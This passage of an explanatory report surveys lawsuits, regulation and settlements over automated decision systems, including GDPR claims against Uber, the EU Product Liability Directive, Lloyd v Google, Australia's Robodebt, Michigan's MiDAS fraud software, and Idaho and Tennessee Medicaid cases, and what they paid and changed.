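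The European Union's *Article 18 Disclosure of evidence* (2020) allows a court to order a company to hand over documents once the organisation suing it has produced the evidence reasonably available to it and pointed to further evidence that the company controls. UnitedHealth's patients might have met that test with STAT's articles. They would probably have had more trouble getting every company document analysing nH Predict, because national procedure still governs the order and many European judges are used to requests for specific documents.

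### What data protection law adds

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and it must provide safeguards. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the safeguards must include the right to have a human review the decision and to contest it.

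A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's highest court made that harder for credit agencies in *SCHUFA* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply directly to the vendor that calculates the score, whereas Mobley's lawyers in California need an argument about agency to reach the vendor.

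The GDPR also gives people a right to their own data and to "meaningful information" about the logic of such decisions. People can use this right before suing, which partly makes up for the lack of American-style discovery. Drivers whom Uber had dismissed used it in the Netherlands, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court refused to let the company withhold an explanation as a trade secret. When Uber failed to comply, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. In 2025 the EU's highest court allowed slightly more room for secrecy, ruling that a court or regulator weighs the trade secret against the person's right to an explanation.

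But each person gets only their own data. To compare how a program treats different groups, an organisation has to collect files from many volunteers, who may not be typical.

### The Dutch claim over Uber's pay

Uber used to pay European drivers mainly by time and distance, but from 2020 it moved to a price that software sets for each trip. In September 2026 WIE International, a Dutch non-profit foundation, filed a collective claim in Amsterdam for anyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or Britain. Drivers aren't consumers, so the foundation relies on the broader Dutch law on collective actions, known as WAMCA.

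WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, makes three accusations:

- Uber's software sets pay and allocates trips without human involvement, in breach of Article 22.
- Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a legal basis and told drivers too little about it.
- From August 2021 to November 2023, Uber sent their data to the United States without the required safeguards.

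The foundation wants Uber to stop the first two practices, destroy the data behind its pay models and compensate drivers. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

Oxera, an economics consultancy working for the foundation, used data that drivers had obtained through access requests to estimate their losses. It found that 66.7% of the British drivers in its sample had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch sample, 48% had lost income, by an average of €7,508. News reports tend to give only these averages, which exclude the drivers who did not lose income. If the other Dutch drivers broke even, the average loss across the whole Dutch sample would be about €3,600, and it would be lower if some of them earned more.

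The estimates have two further weaknesses. Drivers who ask for their data may be the ones who already suspect that their pay has fallen, and pay can fall for other reasons, such as more drivers competing for the same trips. The foundation must also connect the loss to the breach. Uber could have cut its old rates per mile without violating Article 22, so it can argue that the lack of a human decision-maker cost drivers nothing. The foundation would answer that drivers would have stayed on the old rates without the unlawful system, but this may be hard to prove to the judges.

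How much of the loss a claim covers also depends on who signs up. Under WAMCA, Dutch residents are normally included unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. *Invitation* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), puts the number of British drivers potentially affected at 100,000. If Oxera's sample were typical, they would lose about £356 million a year, but if only 10% signed up, the claim would cover about £36 million of that. Recruiting drivers also matters because the GDPR's provision for suing without the consent of those affected doesn't mention compensation.

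Under WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, drivers pay nothing if the claim fails. Innsworth, a litigation funder, covers the costs and can take up to 25% of a driver's compensation if the claim succeeds, or 22.5% from union members.

No court has yet decided whether the claim can go ahead as a collective action. Dutch courts hold such cases for three months after registration so that other organisations can file competing claims, as they did in the case described in Rechtbank Midden-Nederland's *Vonnis in incident van 2 juni 2021* (2021). For a claim filed in early September, that period ends in about early December. The judges must then consider the foundation's funding, how well it represents drivers, and whether the drivers' claims are similar enough.

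Uber will probably dispute the last point. In January 2026 an Amsterdam appeal court declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026). Some drivers had supported Uber in that case and described themselves as independent entrepreneurs. Pay-setting is a better subject for a collective claim than employment status because the software prices every driver's trips, whatever kind of business the driver runs. But the amount each driver lost is still an individual matter. *Ontvankelijkheid bij collectieve schadevergoedingsactie wegens privacyschendingen van internetgebruikers* (2025) describes an earlier Dutch privacy case in which the claimant tried to avoid that problem by asking for €500 for each of about ten million internet users. However, the EU's highest court has held that people are entitled to compensation for a GDPR breach only if it caused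 them some damage.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending drivers' accounts automatically. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine is probably larger than anything the drivers could soon win, but none of it goes to them, and it concerns suspensions rather than pay. The Dutch authority had also fined Uber €290 million in 2024 over data transfers, which gives the foundation's third accusation the strongest starting point.

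### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU is also about to make it easier to sue over defective software. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it online. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. A correction changed the date from December 9, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

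An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate, and can require it in a form people can understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

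- The company failed to disclose evidence that the court had ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or its link to the harm. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions, but they still give it a stronger reason to produce its records than Rule 37(e) gives an American company, because a European claimant doesn't have to prove that the company meant to hide anything.

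Few people harmed by automated decisions about work, housing or credit will be able to use these rules. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover financial loss alone, or discrimination. Suppose a program wrongly predicts that a patient can manage at home, her insurer stops paying for her nursing home, and she goes home and breaks a hip. She might have a claim against the program's maker if she could show that the prediction led to the fall. If she stayed and paid for her own care, as Frances Walter did, she would have no claim under the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability that would have helped with some of the claims the directive doesn't cover, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

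National governments are also late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished writing the directive into their own law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Finland's and Sweden's drafts may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex products, which could conflict with the directive's requirement of uniform rules.

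### *Lloyd v Google* and the British gap

Britain had left the EU before the Representative Actions Directive took effect and has no general opt-out class action. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, tried to create a near equivalent for data claims. He accused Google of secretly tracking more than four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012, and sued on behalf of all of them under an old rule that lets one person represent others with the "same interest". He suggested damages of £750 each, about £3 billion in total.

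The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). It held that the data protection law of the time allowed compensation only for financial loss or distress, not for merely losing control of data. Even without that requirement, the court would have needed to know what Google had done with each person's data, because someone it tracked for months might deserve more than someone it barely tracked. Lloyd had left out individual circumstances so that everyone in the claim would have the same interest, but the remaining facts did not show that any particular user deserved compensation.

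The court left room for a two-stage suit, in which a representative would ask for a ruling that the company broke the law and people could then claim their losses separately. But a funder would have to pay for the first stage with no return from it. The rule might also allow a representative to claim damages if everyone had lost the same amount, for example if a lender had unlawfully charged every applicant a fixed fee. It is poorly suited to wrongful refusals of credit, because the losses differ from person to person.

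Later claimants have had little more success. In 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a similar claim for about 1.6 million patients whose hospital records had gone to Google's DeepMind, because the patients' circumstances varied. Britain does allow opt-out suits over breaches of competition law, including one against Meta over how Facebook collects data. But these suits require an agreement between companies or a dominant firm, and an ordinary employer or landlord is not dominant.

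Otherwise, people have to sign up to join a claim. Courts can manage many such claims together under a *group litigation order*. Workers can also bring discrimination claims in employment tribunals, where each side usually pays its own costs. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, sued Uber Eats in a tribunal over face checks that he said had made him lose his work. The company settled in 2024, but the case covered only him. Parliament has since relaxed the British version of Article 22, so more automated decisions are lawful as long as people can ask for human review.

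### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt case shows how much an opt-out class action can achieve when the shared question is simple. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated system to look for people it had overpaid in social security. The system, which was not AI in any modern sense, compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. When it lacked better information, it treated their annual income as earned evenly through the year.

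Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$600 each fortnight. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, a system that applies this average to the fortnights when she had no income calculates that she should have received only A$150 each time. It produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

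The agency then expected people to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, was twice pursued for more than A$14,000, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The law based benefits on what people had actually earned each fortnight, so an average income could not prove a debt. The government conceded this in November 2019 in an individual case brought by Deanna Amato. The class action began the same month.

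The government settled a year later, as the trial was due to start. It agreed to repay A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline from The Conversation. It had announced most of the repayments that May, so the clearest gain from the suit was the interest. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* notes that this sum also had to cover legal costs. The Federal Court approved the deal in June 2021. The judge called the scheme a shameful chapter in public administration, but on the evidence before him he thought the government had more likely blundered than deliberately broken the law.

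That evidence was incomplete. After a change of government in 2022, a royal commission (a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents) examined who had known what. In its July 2023 report, the commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal to ministers left the problem out. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same view in a draft, but officials never had the firm finalise it. Attorney-client privilege would normally have kept such advice from the plaintiffs, as it kept Workday's bias tests from Mobley's lawyers.

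The findings made it possible to bring a more serious claim, *misfeasance in public office*. This requires proof that officials knew they were exceeding their powers or were reckless about it, and that they were at least reckless about the harm they would cause. In September 2024 the class's lawyers appealed against their own earlier settlement and sought to add this claim. A year later, before an appeal court had decided whether to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original interest payment.

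A private insurer is unlikely to face the same sequence of events. The government needed legal authority for every debt, so one ruling on averaging could decide most of the case. Its own files also identified the people affected. It made no profit for shareholders, and taxpayers funded the compensation. The ministers who agreed to the second settlement belonged to a different party from those who had run the scheme. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government. New managers at a company can also blame their predecessors, but they rarely give a public inquiry access to the company's legal advice.

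The court approved the second settlement on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. It could cost the government A$548.5 million, including A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment should be around A$3,800. Those who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments are due to start in mid-2028. The class action had included people automatically, but they had to register to receive any of the new money, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

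## What finished cases paid and what they changed

A successful suit can compensate the people a system harmed, force a change to the system, or pressure other organisations to check theirs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. Nearly ten years after a judge struck down Idaho's formula for Medicaid budgets, the state still had no replacement. Michigan stopped its software from accusing people of fraud more than eight years before the class action over those accusations paid anyone.

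The American cases that have gone furthest concern public benefits. They are an imperfect guide to suits against insurers and employers, because private firms don't have the government's constitutional duty to give people *due process* (fair notice and a chance to be heard) before taking away their benefits.

### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for unemployment benefit fraud. The system applied fixed rules, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described as logic trees in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS sent a questionnaire to anyone whose claim it flagged. People who didn't return it, or who chose certain multiple-choice answers, were found to have committed fraud, often before any employee had looked at the case. The finding became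 final unless they protested within 30 days. The state could then take their wages and tax refunds, and the law at the time allowed penalties of up to four times the overpayment.

The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 and later rechecked those that nobody had appealed. (The patients suing UnitedHealth have no such check to support their 90% reversal rate.) The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an early stage of this work, when reviewers had overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

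| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement may have helped, though investigators may also have received a different kind of case. The agency still withdrew about 9,900 findings that investigators had handled. A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. In most reversals, the agency decided that it had overpaid someone who had not intended fraud.

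The state refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about $520. A lawyer for people suing the agency told Michigan Public (2017) that the total was "a drop in the bucket". By February 2019, only about 500 people had not claimed their refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

Those people were the class in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in state court in September 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state had first taken on or after March 9, 2015, because state law gave claimants only six months to act. In 2022 the court held that they could claim damages from the state for violating Michigan's constitution, and the state settled for $20 million.

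MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that of the roughly 40,000 people the agency first thought were affected, 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. After about $6.6 million for lawyers and some administrative costs, $13.2 million remained. Of that, $8.8 million went to economic losses, about $2,700 per claimant, and 969 people received an average of $4,131 more for hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy. Their lawyers said every eligible claimant would get back more than the state had seized. But someone whose tax refund the state took in February 2015 got nothing from the settlement.

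### The contractors' $180,000

In 2017 Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued three contractors that had worked on the system, along with 19 agency employees. The judge dismissed the claims against SAS Institute, a software company, because its software had played no part in the plaintiffs' injuries, according to *BSP Wins Dismissal of Putative Class Action* (2020) by BSP Law, the firm that represented it. The judge later refused to certify a class, which left four plaintiffs with individual claims.

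In June 2023 the federal appeals court ruled for the last two agency supervisors because of *qualified immunity*, under which an official owes damages only for violating a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The same court had allowed the claim to proceed earlier, when the complaint alleged that MiDAS cut people off without warning. Discovery showed that the four plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS flagged them. They had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful. Plaintiffs who were still receiving benefits when MiDAS cut them off might have done better.

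The remaining contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). They paid the four plaintiffs $180,000, and both insisted that they would have won at trial (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). The average of $45,000 each, before any legal fees, was far more than most *Bauserman* claimants received, but the total was less than 1% of what the state paid in that case. The settlement did not resolve whether a vendor is responsible when an agency tells it to automate accusations of fraud.

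### Michigan's later conduct

A separate federal suit by the United Auto Workers union and others ended in February 2017 with promises about notices and collections. One was that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency would keep delaying collection while someone appealed a fraud finding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

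In January 2022 other workers sued the agency for demanding repayment of pandemic benefits before resolving their protests and appeals. It settled the case, *Saunders*, for $55 million in 2025. The agency may not have broken its earlier promise, which covered fraud findings, because *Saunders* concerned overpayments more generally. But it repeated much the same mistake on a larger scale. The new settlement bars it from collecting until people have used up their appeals and had a chance to ask for a waiver, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

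The agency finally replaced its whole computer system in November 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). State officials say automating routine work will give staff more time for complicated claims. That is a reasonable aim, but nobody yet knows how often the new system makes mistakes.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. When the state cut their budgets, it refused to disclose the formula because it considered the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Several of these adults sued in January 2012, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents the class. They won an early order that stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015.

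In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process. He also found the notices inadequate and required the state to find a suitable person to help each participant before confirming a cut. Richard Eppink, one of the class's lawyers, later said that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records as unusable and built the formula on the rest.

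The state agreed to develop a new budget tool, and Winmill approved the settlement in January 2017. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the two sides had hoped to finish within two years. When the state still hadn't finished after three years, Winmill set a deadline of June 2022, which the state also missed.

Idaho gave several reasons for waiting. It had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and the federal Medicaid agency wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side while the conditions on that money applied. Winmill thought the state could at least have looked for funds to run both, or asked him for more time.

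The other obstacle was the publisher of the new assessment, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. The class wanted the user's manual so that people could check whether an assessor had scored them properly, but the publisher refused. In 2023 a magistrate judge told the two sides to work out a plan with the publisher for disclosing the manual in cases where a budget cut raised doubts about the scoring. If that failed, they could choose another safeguard, such as independent assessors who had the manual, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again with a different tool. A government that agrees to replace a secret formula therefore needs to settle what it may disclose before it chooses a supplier.

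In March 2025 Winmill held the state in contempt of court, although he thought it had made serious efforts and called part of its defence "a close call". He ordered the state to pay one year of the class lawyers' fees for monitoring the settlement, but refused to strengthen the class's interim protections. By then he had appointed a *special master*, an outside expert who helps a court supervise compliance. In November 2025 the ACLU still listed no new system.

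The class still gained a good deal. Until a new tool is ready, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The settlement aimed to change the system, and federal courts generally can't order a state to compensate people for past losses. But preventing a cut helps someone who needs daily care more than a cheque ten years later.

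### Tennessee's eligibility system

In March 2019 Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, introduced software that checks whether people still qualify. Grusin and Edwards (2024) note in *Case Explainer* that the consulting firm Deloitte operates it. Their organisation, the National Health Law Program, helped bring the case. The software ended some people's coverage without considering a disability or other circumstance that would have qualified them, according to WPLN's *A court ruling against TennCare drops*.

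Thirty-five children and adults filed the class action *A.M.C. v. Smith* in 2020. On August 26, 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had acted unlawfully. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court, 2024) opens with the statement that getting benefits should not take "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering". He found faults in the software, the notices and access to hearings. He also wrote that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before fixing system-wide errors, as quoted in the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*.

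The ruling found TennCare at fault more than four years after the suit began. The judge sent the two sides to mediation and put off deciding what TennCare had to change, according to Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules*. The defendant was TennCare's director. Deloitte, which ran the software, was not a party, so the ruling imposed no cost on it.

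### Money, change and fault compared

| Case | Time taken | Money | Change to the system | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bauserman*, Michigan | Over 8 years | $20 million | The agency had stopped automatic findings before the suit. | A state official apologised in 2017. |
| *Cahoo*, Michigan contractors | Nearly 7 years | $180,000 for four people | None | Both contractors denied it. |
| *K.W.*, Idaho | 4 years to a ruling, nearly 14 without a new tool | No compensation fund | The cuts stopped, and people kept their old budgets. | The judge found a violation, then contempt. |
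| *A.M.C.*, Tennessee | Over 4 years to a ruling | None in the ruling | Left for mediation or a later order | The judge found violations. |
| SafeRent | 2½ years | Up to $2.275 million | Limits on scores for voucher holders for five years | No admission |
| Earnest | No trial | $2.5 million | Regular testing and written policies | No court finding |
| Robodebt | About 6½ years, including the second settlement | A$751 million repaid, A$112 million in interest, then A$475 million | The government stopped relying on averaged income. | The government conceded illegality in a separate case. |

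None of the settlements that paid people included a judgment that the defendant had broken the law. Judges did find violations in Idaho and Tennessee, but plaintiffs in those cases were largely unable to get compensation. Someone who needs a finding to use in another suit may therefore gain more from a case that pays nothing. The size of a payment is also a poor guide to how much a system changed. The Idaho case kept people's care in place without a compensation fund, while the *Bauserman* settlement paid $20 million over a practice that had already stopped.

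The table probably makes group suits look more effective than they are, because it leaves out suits that judges dismissed or that named plaintiffs settled quietly for themselves.

### Lawsuits and other causes of change

It can be hard to tell what caused a change, as in Michigan. The union's federal suit began in April 2015, the agency switched off the automatic findings in August, and *Bauserman* followed in September. The filing of *Bauserman* therefore can't have caused the switch-off, though the earlier suit might have. The agency says the 2017 agreement put into writing what it had done since August 2015, but that doesn't explain why it made the change.

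Others also put pressure on the state. Congressman Sander Levin requested the review that found the 93% error rate, and the US Department of Labor and the state's auditor general criticised MiDAS. When the state announced its $20.8 million in refunds, the official in charge thanked Levin and the state legislature. An agency has reason not to credit the people suing it, but political pressure is at least as likely as litigation to explain the refunds, which reached about 12 times as many people as the *Bauserman* settlement.

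After *Bauserman*, the agency's director acknowledged that the suit had "pointed out the limitations" of its computers, according to Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency had signed a contract with Deloitte for a replacement in April 2023, six months after announcing the settlement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023)). But the existing system was about ten years old by then and had struggled with the surge in claims during the pandemic, so the state might well have replaced it anyway.

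The Idaho case is the clearest example of a suit changing what happened to people. The state had made the cuts, refused to explain them and fought the order against them on appeal, so it would almost certainly have kept using the formula if the plaintiffs had not sued. The SafeRent and Earnest agreements are also fairly good evidence that suits can change practices, because each company accepted specific limits that no new statute required. The effect of the Robodebt class action is harder to assess because Deanna Amato's individual case and the royal commission also contributed so much to the outcome.

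### How much money reaches the class

The best general study of claims rates is *Consumers and Class Actions*, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 2019. The FTC used its legal powers to get records from seven large settlement administrators and examined 149 consumer cases. Where people had to file a claim, the median claims rate was 9%. The average weighted by number of notices was 4%, because the largest settlements tended to have the lowest rates.

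If 14% of the 1,000 people notified in one settlement file claims, and 4% of the million notified in another do, the median claim rate is 9%, but only about 4% of all the people notified have claimed. The median is a better guide to what happens in a typical case, while the overall rate is a better guide to a typical class member's chance of getting paid.

About 10% of people filed a claim when they got a mailed packet with a claim form, compared with 3% when they got an email, though administrators may have chosen email for cases with less at stake. The study covered classes whose members the administrators could contact directly. Claim rates are usually much lower when people learn of a settlement only from advertisements.

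The claims rate in *Bauserman* was 39%. Class members had lost hundreds or thousands of dollars to a state that had their names and addresses, so they had more reason to respond than someone with a $10 claim over a food label. About 22% of class members claimed in Facebook's $650 million settlement over face recognition in Illinois, which a judge approved in 2021, and they received roughly $400 each. These examples suggest that the FTC's averages are too low for many automated decisions about care, work or benefits, where the sums are large.

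Paying people without requiring a claim works far better when the defendant knows whom it owes and how much. In *An Empirical Look at Compensation in Consumer Class Actions* (2015), Fitzpatrick and Gilbert studied 15 settlements over bank overdraft fees. The share of people who got paid varied enormously and was highest in settlements that paid customers automatically. An insurer that wrongly denied bills could do the same from its own files, but an employer couldn't, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have got the job.

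Lawyers' fees take a substantial part of the money. Eisenberg, Miller and Germano looked at class settlements from 2009 to 2013 in *Attorneys' Fees in Class Actions* (2017) and found that fees averaged 27% of what the class recovered. The shares in the finished cases over automated decisions vary much more:

| Settlement | Lawyers' share of the total |
|---|---|
| Robodebt, second settlement | About 2.5% |
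| *Bauserman* | About 32% |
| SafeRent | Up to 48%, including costs |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the fund. Proving how a scoring model works costs about the same whether the class stands to recover $2 million or $200 million. Lawyers can therefore take a high percentage of a small fund without overcharging, though the class is left with a smaller share when the fund is small.

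### Effects on organisations that nobody sued

No study has measured whether a suit over one automated decision system led other deployers to change theirs, so the evidence comes from other kinds of liability. The research on bread prices and securities disclosure suggests that the threat of a class action can influence companies. Three further studies separate that threat from other causes or compare it with an alternative.

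Hopkins, in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (2018), studied the effects of a 1999 appeals court ruling that made it harder to bring securities fraud suits in the western states. After the ruling, companies based there became more likely to misstate their accounts than companies elsewhere. This is good evidence for general deterrence, since most of those companies were not being sued. But false accounts usually come to light eventually and can wipe billions off a company's market value. A rejected job applicant may never find out that software was involved, so an employer has less to fear from a lawsuit.

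*Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), by Kalev and Dobbin, compared discrimination lawsuits with *compliance reviews*, in which federal officials examine a contractor's employment practices. It used about three decades of data on who became a manager. The reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects than the lawsuits, probably because they changed how firms made routine decisions. Officials don't choose firms at random, so the comparison isn't an experiment, but it supports terms like Earnest's regular testing over a payment alone.

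The threat of a lawsuit can also change behaviour without improving it. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients can't sue over care in military hospitals but their families can. Hospital spending was about 5% lower for patients who couldn't sue, and they found no measurable harm to those patients' health. They called this evidence suggestive. It suggests that doctors may respond to the threat of a suit with extra care that does little for patients. An insurer could similarly add another doctor's signature to each denial, which would look good in court, without giving that doctor time to read the file.

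Researchers could look for such effects directly by comparing wrongful Medicaid terminations before and after the 2024 Tennessee ruling in other states that use similar Deloitte software. WPLN reports that about 25 states use such software and that journalists had found the same kinds of problem in all of them. Researchers would have to allow for the end of pandemic protections in 2023, which led every state to remove people from Medicaid at about the same time. Michigan chose Deloitte while the Tennessee case was pending, so the suit did not stop another state from hiring the firm. That choice does not show whether Michigan officials asked harder questions or Deloitte took more care.

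### Insurance and indemnities

A large settlement may cost the defendant much less than the headline figure, because many employers have insurance for discrimination claims and a contract may include an *indemnity*, a promise by one company to cover another's losses.

Suppose an employer settles a hiring case for $10 million. It pays the first $500,000 and its insurer pays the rest, then raises the premium by $300,000 a year for five years. The employer pays $2 million in all, a fifth of the settlement. Insurance needn't weaken deterrence if the insurer requires bias tests or charges careless employers more. But for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the market for directors' and officers' insurance and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Nobody has done a comparable study of insurance for automated decisions.

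A company can't insure against every loss. California law bars coverage for losses from wilful wrongdoing, and many courts won't make an insurer reimburse a company for returning money it had no right to keep. A health insurer that had to pay bills it wrongly denied would therefore probably bear most of that cost itself, while an employer that had to compensate rejected applicants might not.

Some insurers are also withdrawing cover for generative AI. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes it from general liability policies. The exclusion gives a firm more reason to be careful, but if the firm is small, it leaves less money for the people harmed. It may not apply to a conventional scoring model, or to the separate policies that cover discrimination.

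An indemnity can strengthen or weaken the incentive to fix software, depending on who gives it. If a vendor agrees to cover its customers' losses, the cost falls on the company that can correct the program for everyone. But vendors often cap what they will pay. With a $200,000 cap, the vendor in the hiring example would cover 2% of the settlement. If the customers instead agree to cover the vendor's losses, the vendor has less reason to look for faults. These contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell who paid.

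Michigan taxpayers paid the $20 million in *Bauserman*, which the legislature set aside in September 2022. The two supervisors whom Cahoo sued owed nothing, and the contractors' $180,000 was the only money the case recovered from the companies that helped build the system.
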